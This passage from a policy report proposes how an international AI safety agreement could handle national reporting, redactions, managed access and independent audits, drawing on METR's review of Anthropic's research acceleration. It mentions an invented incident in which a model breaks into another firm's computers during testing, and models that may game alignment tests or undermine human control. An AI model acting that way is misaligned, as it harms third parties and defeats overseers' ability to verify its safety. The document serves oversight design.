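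The three-yearly conference would thus be left to judge whether the treaty as a whole works, a sensible division of labour that the example agreement could copy. But the draft does not specify who may call a special session, so a party under suspicion could argue that none was required. Every party must also accept any amendment to the main text, so a review conference might conclude that the treaty was failing and be unable to change it.

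### Which existing forum could host a review

A new agreement could set up its own conference, as most treaties do, or use a meeting that governments already attend. Four existing meetings are candidates, each with a different weakness.

The AI summits bring together the right participants, governments and developers, and the Seoul commitments were made at one of them. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). But the gaps between summits have grown each time, from six months between Bletchley and Seoul to nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva. Each host also sets its own agenda, so a review that depended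 on the host's interest could be dropped at any summit. The Swiss government wants to establish stable processes for dialogue, which might help.

**The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** has the widest membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a scientific panel that must present its findings at every Dialogue. The UN counted delegations from 163 countries at the first, in Geneva in July 2026. The second will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

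This falls short of examining anyone's conduct. In two days, 163 delegations would barely have time to speak for five minutes each, and the first co-chairs reported that views still differed on the scope and institutional form of AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) traces the underlying difficulty to the Dialogue's universal membership, which gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept. The scientific panel's reports could still be useful evidence for a review held elsewhere.

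The G20 includes the United States, China, Britain, France and Canada, and so most of the states where frontier developers work. Britain takes over the presidency for 2027, and the summit is on 27 and 28 November that year. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His proposed safeguards include incident reporting by developers and independent assessment of how well they manage risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

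He has not proposed that governments review one another. That could change, because the plans are still at an early stage. In a written answer of 27 November, the Foreign Office promised full details of its priorities only after the G20 summit in Miami (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block a compact, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The G20 presidency also moves to another country each year, and the next one might not want to follow up.

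**The US-China dialogue** includes the two governments that matter most. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular exchange on AI's risks and benefits, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the line. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. There is nothing to review yet. The channel could carry incident notices between the two countries, but other states would have no right to see them.

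The summits look like the best place to hold the example agreement's yearly meeting, provided that the agreement sets its own dates. Delegates could meet every June, alongside the summit whenever the dates match. The G20 is better suited to adopting a review clause than to carrying out the review. Guterres's deadline for a UN framework is 23 November 2027, four days before the G20 leaders meet in Manchester, so diplomats could negotiate one clause for both the framework and the G20 text.

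## Reporting: what each party files and what the public sees

The parties to the example agreement would meet every June, and each government would file its national report in April, two months ahead. Delegates would get most of their facts about the other parties from these reports. If the reports were vague, delegates would spend much of the meeting on questions that a form could have settled.

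### What goes into a national report

*The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, is a useful model. It covers the duties in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, from legislation to emergency planning. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, wrote one part, because the company that holds a plant's licence is primarily responsible for its safety.

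An AI report could also start with the law that implements each commitment. The state would name the law, give the date it took effect and say how many times the regulator had used its powers. The count matters because a regulator may have strong legal powers and never use them.

The report then lists the covered models in the state's jurisdiction, with the developer of each and the dates of its release and first internal use. It also lists large training runs. Readers need this list to judge the rest of the report, because five evaluations would be a perfect record for a state with five models but a poor one for a state with nine.

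For each model, the state names the outside evaluator and gives the dates when the evaluator got access and delivered its report. The state should also give the evaluator's main result, so that the other parties learn if a developer released a model the evaluator had found dangerous.

An entry on an incident needs three dates (when the developer discovered it, when the developer told the government and when the government told the other parties) and a plain account of what happened. California already asks developers for a similar report, which includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

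The state then copies each point the last review left open, in the reviewers' words, and writes below each one what it has done in response. Otherwise a state could avoid an awkward question by leaving it out of its report.

A confidential annex for the other parties holds facts that would help an attacker or a competitor, such as an unfixed security flaw or the test results of an unreleased model. The public part should still list the annex's contents by title, so that outsiders know what kind of information is being withheld.

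### How a host state gets the facts from its developers

A government can describe its own laws without help, but it needs information from AI developers for almost everything else it reports. Even information from other public bodies can be hard to get. Daniel Feakes, who heads the Biological Weapons Convention's small support unit, said in a briefing that many of the officials who compile their countries' yearly returns have no legal authority to demand the information they need from other national institutions (United Nations, 2025).

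In late 2026, the European Union and California both required AI developers to report on their work. In the EU, developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its risks. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text on how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most advanced models, and to report serious incidents. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

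The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish some information and report other information only to the state. Large developers publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Developers also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The confidential reports mostly cover internal use and incidents. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every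 three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose (Wilson Sonsini, 2025).

Incident reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries without the companies' names, according to ObjectSecurity, a software vendor.

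A host state in the example agreement could not copy California's 15-day reporting deadline, because a developer could then lawfully use all the time the state has to tell the other parties.

Developers in the EU report to the Commission, and those in California report to a state agency, so if France and the United States joined an agreement like the invented one, neither national government would automatically have the facts for its national report. California's law even lets a developer meet its incident duties by following a federal rule, if the state has designated one, and that rule need not require any report to California (CounselStack). By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so an American report might have to draw on several state agencies.

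The host state's law should name one national office to receive every filing and allow it to share their contents with the other parties. Developers would file each required date as the event happened, using the same fields as the national report. In April the office would mainly have to add up and check the filings it already had.

A named officer of the company should sign each filing. California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A similar rule would partly protect a government that repeats a developer's figures to 19 other states.

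### How existing reporting schemes perform

AI companies already have an international reporting form. In 2023, the G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers. They later asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to find ways to monitor the code's use. Since February 2025, any organisation has been able to answer the OECD's voluntary questionnaire on how it applies the code. The questions cover risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, marking AI-made content, safety research and wider human interests, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

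The first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all filed. The OECD's analysis found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure (Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025)). But the analysis relied on the companies' own accounts of their work.

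A Brookings Institution comparison from January 2026 was more critical. According to the summary in Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, it found that most organisations wrote about governance and risk in general terms and gave few figures. Some described particular models and others described the whole company, so their answers were hard to compare. The organisations reported some benefits, such as clearer internal responsibility for risk.

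In May 2026 the OECD released a simpler version, with different questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Wider participation was one of the aims, and the separate questions should make reports easier to compare. A review of frontier models, though, would gain more from detailed reports by the ten leading developers than from another hundred reports by organisations that don't train models.

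The Council of Europe's AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024) would make reporting a legal duty for states. Each party would have to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it had done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. Nobody has had to report yet because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot take effect before February 2027, and no report can be due before February 2029.

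Even then, the reports may contain little about unreleased frontier models. The convention does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use.

Under the Paris Agreement, nearly every country reports and experts check the results. Parties file a transparency report every two years, with common tables for the figures, though the least developed countries and small island states may decide for themselves when to report. By July 2026, 105 parties had met all the mandatory reporting requirements and 14 had not, according to UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026).

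The compliance committee writes to governments that are late but has no power to punish them. In one year it opened 208 cases over missing reports and climate plans, and another 13 mandatory reports then arrived between October 2025 and March 2026. The letters probably helped, although some of those governments may have been about to file anyway.

Review of the reports has lagged behind filing. Countries had filed 130 first reports, according to the Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement's *Transparency Outlook*. By the end of 2025, a year after the deadline, teams had completed 50 reviews, with over 300 experts taking part, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. After its review, each country answers questions from the others in a session. UN Climate Change expected 108 parties to still be waiting for that session after the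 November 2026 round, with their second reports due on 31 December.

The example agreement would have a much shorter queue, since only four of its 20 parties have developers to report on. The other 16 could file half a page each. But an agreement with 100 parties would need to decide in advance which reports experts read first, and the host states' reports are the obvious choice.

Yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1987 and cover disease outbreaks and vaccine plants as well as laboratories. The record is 113 returns in one year. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had filed for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Between 2020 and 2025, the number of parties that met the April deadline rose from 39 to 67, and the number that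 had never filed fell from 62 to 35. The support unit has trained officials from 145 parties since 2022, which has presumably contributed to the improvement. Bhutan's delegate argued in 2025 that states fail to file mainly because they lack resources rather than political will.

Few people seem to read the returns. At a 2024 workshop, the support unit surveyed about 60 of the officials responsible for them. Only 7% regularly looked at other countries' returns, while 59% hardly ever or never did. The sample was small and not representative, but these are the people one would most expect to be interested. The parties do not discuss the returns together, though 77% of those surveyed saw value in doing so.

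### A fixed form or free narrative

A fixed form lets readers compare parties line by line and easily notice blank answers. It also makes public pressure easier, since a journalist can turn 20 completed forms into a ranking in an afternoon. It does less to encourage candour, because a government that answers every question correctly has no reason to mention a problem the form doesn't ask about.

Forms also go out of date and are hard to change. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention last made major changes to theirs in 1991 and minor ones in 2011. In August 2026 they were still arguing over how to handle proposals for changing the system, including a Russian proposal on overseas military laboratories (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Delegates worried in 2025 that fewer states would file if the forms asked for more information (CBW Events, *Confidence-building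 and transparency plus taking stock*, 2025).

A government can explain why something went wrong better in a free narrative than in a set of boxes. An official can use the space to admit that the regulator has too few engineers, but can also fill it with statements of good intentions. The Hiroshima reports suggest that companies tend to answer in general terms when the questions allow it, and such answers are of little use to delegates or journalists.

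The example agreement should use a form for anything with a date or a number, and require a short explanation wherever the form shows a missed deadline. The form belongs in the technical annex.

### Publishing by default or by consent

The OECD publishes every Hiroshima report in full and names the organisation that submitted it. But each party to the Biological Weapons Convention chooses whether the public may read its return. In August 2025, 65% of the returns for that year were restricted to other parties, so the public could read returns from about 36 countries, fewer than one in five parties.

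The argument for publishing reports only with each government's consent is that governments will be franker with one another than with the public. That may be true, and some states would probably stop filing if publication were compulsory. But frank reports are useful only if somebody reads them, and the survey suggests that other governments mostly don't. Requiring consent also means that researchers can compare only the countries that chose to publish, which are unlikely to be typical.

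If reports are public by default, outsiders can spot things that busy delegates miss. A developer's former employee, for example, might notice that a model is missing from the list. But companies and governments will write more cautiously, and a state that admits to three incidents may look worse than one that never asked its developers about any. Publication also doesn't guarantee pressure. According to the summary of the Brookings comparison, only about half of the people working with AI had heard of the Hiroshima framework, and few knew it well.

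On balance, the example agreement should make reports public by default and let a party withhold particular items, but not the whole report. California's law takes roughly this approach, making frameworks public and keeping incident reports confidential. An item about a security flaw could move from the annex to the public part once the developer has fixed the flaw.

### How reporting fails and how to notice

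Missing and late reports are the easiest failures to notice. The secretariat can publish a list of the parties that have filed the morning after the deadline, and it should keep accepting reports after that. *How to submit*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), advises governments that a late report is much better than none. In the example agreement, though, delegates meet in June, and a report that arrives that month is nearly useless to them, so the list should also show the date of each filing.

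Another failure is copying text from the previous cycle. Someone new to the job will naturally start from last year's file, and in the biological weapons survey, 42% of officials had worked on the returns for only one or two years. The secretariat can compare each report with the previous one and send the marked-up copy to the reviewers. Identical wording in the legal section may just mean that the law hasn't changed, but if the section on evaluations is identical in a year when developers released several new models, it has not been properly updated.

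The hardest failure to catch is an answer that describes policy when the question was about conduct. For example, a party might write "Developers must obtain an independent evaluation before release" when it should have written "Developers released five models, and evaluators had reported on four of them beforehand." A reviewer can test a report by striking out every sentence that would have been just as true if no developer had trained or released anything that year, which will leave very little of a bad report.

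An answer of "none" can also mislead, sometimes unintentionally. A government that reports no incidents may have asked every developer and received a clear answer, or it may have heard nothing. The form should include a field for when the regulator last asked about incidents and whom it asked.

### A sample report

The report below is invented, as are the host state, its three developers and all the dates. It covers the hypothetical break-in of 1 March.

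| Section | National report of Host State A, 1 April 2028 to 31 March 2029 (filed 14 April 2029) |
|---|---|
| Legal measures | The Frontier Models Act has been in force since 1 January 2028. Parliament extended it to internal use on 10 September 2028. The regulator demanded documents four times and has imposed no fines. |
| Covered models | Seven, from Developers A, B and C. Five are on public release and two are in internal use only. |
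| Training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Four. The state gave at least 30 days' notice of three. It gave 12 days' notice of the fourth, because Developer C brought the start forward. |
| Evaluations | For six models, the evaluator reported before first use. Developer B began using the seventh internally on 4 November 2028. The evaluator's report is dated 19 November, 15 days late. No evaluator found a capability above the danger threshold. |
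| Incidents | One. During a test on 1 March 2029, a model of Developer A broke into another firm's computers. Developer A discovered this the same day and told the regulator on 20 March (due 6 March). The state told the other parties on 22 March (due 16 March). The regulator asked all three developers on 1 April whether there had been others, and each answered no in writing. |
| Open points from the last review | "The law does not cover internal use." Closed by the amendment of 10 September 2028. "The regulator cannot confirm when training runs begin." Still open: the regulator obtained data-centre records for two of the four runs. |
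| Confidential annex | (1) Names and test results of the two internal models. (2) Full evaluation reports on all seven models. (3) Technical account of the break-in. The state will publish item 3, with the victim's name removed, once both firms have repaired the flaws. |

This government has admitted to a late evaluation, a late notice of a training run and a late incident report, and has given the dates needed to work out how late each was. In June, delegates will want to know why Developer A waited 19 days and why the state took two more days to pass on news that was already overdue. They may also ask why the regulator hasn't fined anyone.

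The report would look exactly the same if Developer C had an eighth model and had told no one about it.

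## Testing a report when the reviewed party holds the evidence

Proof of an eighth model would be in Developer C's training logs. Most of the evidence behind Host State A's report is also in developers' records. Developer A's alert records show when its staff discovered the break-in, and Developer B's usage records show who first used the seventh model and when. The host state has copies of some of these records, and the other 19 parties have none.

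Developers and governments have good reasons to withhold such records. Training logs contain methods a rival could copy, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. Each outsider who holds a secret also gives thieves another target. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

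A developer that has broken a commitment can give the same reasons for secrecy as one that has kept it, so an examiner who is told only that the evidence is confidential can't tell whether the developer has complied.

### When silence gives a party away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers cannot conceal the quality of their goods by staying silent. They assumed that sellers know the quality and can prove it at no cost, and that sellers may withhold information but may not lie.

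Suppose ten developers each deserve a different mark from 1 to 10 for keeping their commitments, and each can either prove its mark or say nothing. If all of them say nothing, readers assume the average, 5.5, so every developer with a 6 or more gains by proving its mark. Readers then know that the silent developers have 5 or less and assume 3, which gives those with a 4 or 5 a reason to prove theirs. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the developer with a 3 proves its mark, and then the one with a 2 does too. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and readers can infer its mark from its silence.

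This does not hold for AI, so delegates cannot assume the worst of every blank answer. A developer with a 9 may lose more by publishing the training logs that would prove it than by letting readers take it for a 5. Readers also have to know that evidence exists before they can notice it is missing, and they won't miss records about a model they have never heard of. A host state may leave an answer blank because its developers told it nothing.

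The evidence must also be good enough to answer the question, and often it isn't. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Readers must also be willing to draw an unpleasant conclusion from a party's silence, and diplomats may avoid doing so when that party is an ally.

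An agreement can help most by making compliance less burdensome to prove. Suppose an examiner reviews 100 parties and expects 80 of them to comply. If parties can prove compliance only by publishing their records, perhaps 60% of the compliant parties will withhold them, along with 95% of the others. If parties can instead show the records to an examiner under secure conditions, perhaps only 10% of the compliant parties will still refuse.

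| What a party must do to prove compliance | Compliant parties that withhold (of 80) | Non-compliant parties that withhold (of 20) | Chance that a silent party complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish its records | 48 | 19 | 48 of 67, or about 72% |
| Show them under secure access | 8 | 19 | 8 of 27, or about 30% |

In the first case, silence should lower the examiner's estimate that the party is complying only from 80% to 72%, which is hardly enough to act on. In the second, it lowers the estimate to 30%. Non-compliant parties behave the same way in both cases, and silence is stronger evidence of non-compliance in the second only because fewer honest parties stay silent.

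Let *p* be the share of parties expected to comply, *a* the share of compliant parties that withhold evidence, and *b* the share of non-compliant parties that withhold it. The chance that a party that withholds evidence is compliant is then *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

These percentages are invented, and changing them can change the result considerably. If half of the non-compliant parties let the examiner in and hoped she would miss the breach, the probability that a silent party was complying would be 44%. If the examiner had initially expected 95% of parties to comply, and the withholding rates were those in the second row, that probability would be 67%. So refusing secure access is a strong reason to look further, but it doesn't prove a breach.

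### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits, so that an examiner can check a fact without seeing unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows it when one state demands an inspection of another. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before the inspectors enter a room. But if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

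An examiner could test the invented report from Host State A by similar means. The usage records for Developer B's seventh model include everything that staff typed into it. The examiner does not need that text, so an employee at the developer's office could display only the date of each session and the user's team. If anyone outside the training team appears before 4 November, the date in the report is wrong. For the break-in, the examiner would first ask for only the times of all security alerts in the last week of February, then for the contents of any that looked relevant. An alert that an engineer opened on 27 February would undermine Developer A's claim to have discovered the problem on 1 March.

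An unlisted model is harder to find because the examiner has no particular record to ask for. She could pick weeks at random and have the developer account for all the computing it used in them. If a hidden training run took four weeks of the year, a random sample of ten weeks would include at least one of them about 59% of the time, and a sample of 20 would do so about 87% of the time. The examiner must choose the weeks herself and announce them late, or the developer could hide the evidence beforehand.

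These checks work only if the records are genuine. A developer that can edit its own logs could pass every check, so examiners will also want evidence from sources the developer does not control.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal for giving outsiders this kind of access. It calls for private auditors to use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. This information would include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

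They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because audits differ in depth. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

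The levels would help a review conference interpret a clean result. An auditor who studies one of Developer C's listed models at AAL-1 is unlikely to learn about an unlisted one. An AAL-2 audit might uncover the unlisted model through records of computing use, but nobody can yet promise to catch a developer that sets out to deceive. The example agreement's form should therefore give the level of every audit next to its result.

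To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read. That might work, but if the developer supplied the AI, the auditor would again be relying on the reviewed party.

One proposal is for each audit conclusion to state its assumptions and lapse when they stop being true. This matters for a yearly conference because an audit finished in January may no longer describe a developer that has released two models by June.

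Under the proposal, the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Everyone else could get a summary or a redacted version. That would include foreign governments unless an agreement gave them more access, as the example agreement does through its confidential annex.

The contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers and would benefit from more demand for audits. But the contributors also want a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

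### What METR found at Anthropic

In 2026 METR carried out a review in which the reviewed company, Anthropic, held nearly all the evidence. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, since AI that strongly accelerates the development of better AI could produce dangerous capabilities suddenly. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026) and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

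thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a long blog post, quotes METR's account of its access. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training computing and efficiency, headcounts, surveys of staff and internal documents on research that AI did by itself. It also interviewed about 15 key employees, within an agreed scope that left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused information that it considered too sensitive. Two of its researchers met METR often and spent substantial time collecting data and doing analysis. Their help probably made the work possible, but it also meant that METR depended on the reviewed company for part of the analysis as well as the data.

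METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Members of the team disagreed, and the conclusion is the view of most of them.

Part of the evidence is public. On Anthropic's version of a common index of AI capabilities, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

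METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found such self-reports hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

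Alongside the assessment, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic's public risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

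METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could not have found the gap between the two versions from the public report alone. The public sentence was not exactly false, so an examiner who looked only for false statements might have accepted it.

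### What a reader can infer from a redacted report

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including a detailed description of the data METR had seen. According to thezvi, Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. It let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

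Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

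METR reached its headline conclusion itself, so a reader who thinks the team competent and honest should still take a doubling seriously. The published benchmark analysis also suggests acceleration, but by itself it is compatible with only a slight one. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis with public models because, as thezvi points out, the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

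METR's claim about future progress is weaker. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but readers cannot examine its reasons, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. The hidden case for acceleration may still be stronger than the public one, as thezvi takes METR to be implying, but the extent of the redactions doesn't settle this. A developer would want to keep its methods from rivals whether those methods had doubled its speed or raised it by a third.

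Anthropic's agreement with many of the conclusions also adds little evidence for them. Companies usually have little reason to confirm bad news about themselves, but this news was also a sign of fast progress, which attracts investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had warned against this in September. She argued that nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence stays hidden, because evaluators' methods are too immature for others to take their judgement on trust. McCandlish's objection also has force when the evidence is a list of techniques that work, but much less for most of what the example agreement requires. Knowing the date of an evaluator's report, for example, would not help a rival train anything.

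### Rules for redactions

METR carried out its acceleration assessment under terms that let Anthropic remove anything non-public. Later, in October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms and argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

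| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the company can keep out of the published report | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's acceleration assessment | Internal data and about 15 interviews, apart from a few items that Anthropic withheld | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depend on it |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrowly defined items; Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | It can challenge a redaction in public without revealing the content |
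| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Apollo also may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing one engineer's mistake as fact, but it lets OpenAI hold back an inconvenient remark. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

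A report can address most of a reader's doubts about redactions in one sentence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The example agreement could combine the best of these terms. The evaluator would see the full record and write a full report for the confidential annex. The developer would then have 14 days to propose cuts for the public version on grounds listed in the agreement, such as security, trade secrets, personal data and dangerous knowledge, but not embarrassment. The public version would state the length of each cut and the ground for it.

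For every finding affected, the evaluator would state whether the missing material makes its conclusion more favourable than the remaining text suggests, less favourable or no different. Suppose Developer B's evaluator found a way round the seventh model's safeguards, and the developer cut the two pages that describe it. The public version would read: "Two pages removed for security. They make our conclusion less favourable than the remaining text suggests." Delegates would learn nothing about the technique, but they would know what to ask in June. The developer should not be able to redact that statement, though it could ask for a rewording if the statement itself gave the secret away. METR, for example, found that it could not describe some of Anthropic's redactions clearly without revealing what it had agreed to conceal.

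### Who pays, who selects and who can end access

Readers learn less from a published conclusion if the evaluator was not free to reach a different one. Suppose again that an examiner expects 80% of developers to comply. If an evaluator clears 95% of compliant developers and wrongly clears 20% of non-compliant ones, a clean result raises the examiner's estimate that a developer complies to 95%. If the evaluator fears losing its access and clears 80% of non-compliant developers instead, a clean result raises the estimate only to 83%, so the examiner learns almost nothing even from a full audit.

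METR does not take payment for its assessments. Donations fund it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, so it probably has enough money to risk annoying a developer. Its criticism of Anthropic's reports in May and November suggests that it is willing to do so.

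Few evaluators are in that position. Donations might support several more, but probably not enough to audit every developer of covered models every year. When the developer pays, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient one, and wait a set period before moving between jobs in auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

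The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic applies them itself. CNA carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had become more open as talks went on. Because the companies do the choosing, an evaluator that objects to the terms may not be hired.

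Access matters more than money to an evaluator like METR, because access is what makes its work worth funding. Apollo's team of six has four months inside OpenAI, and any further work would need OpenAI's agreement. Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily work is similar, but a bank, unlike an AI company, can't choose its examiners or remove them.

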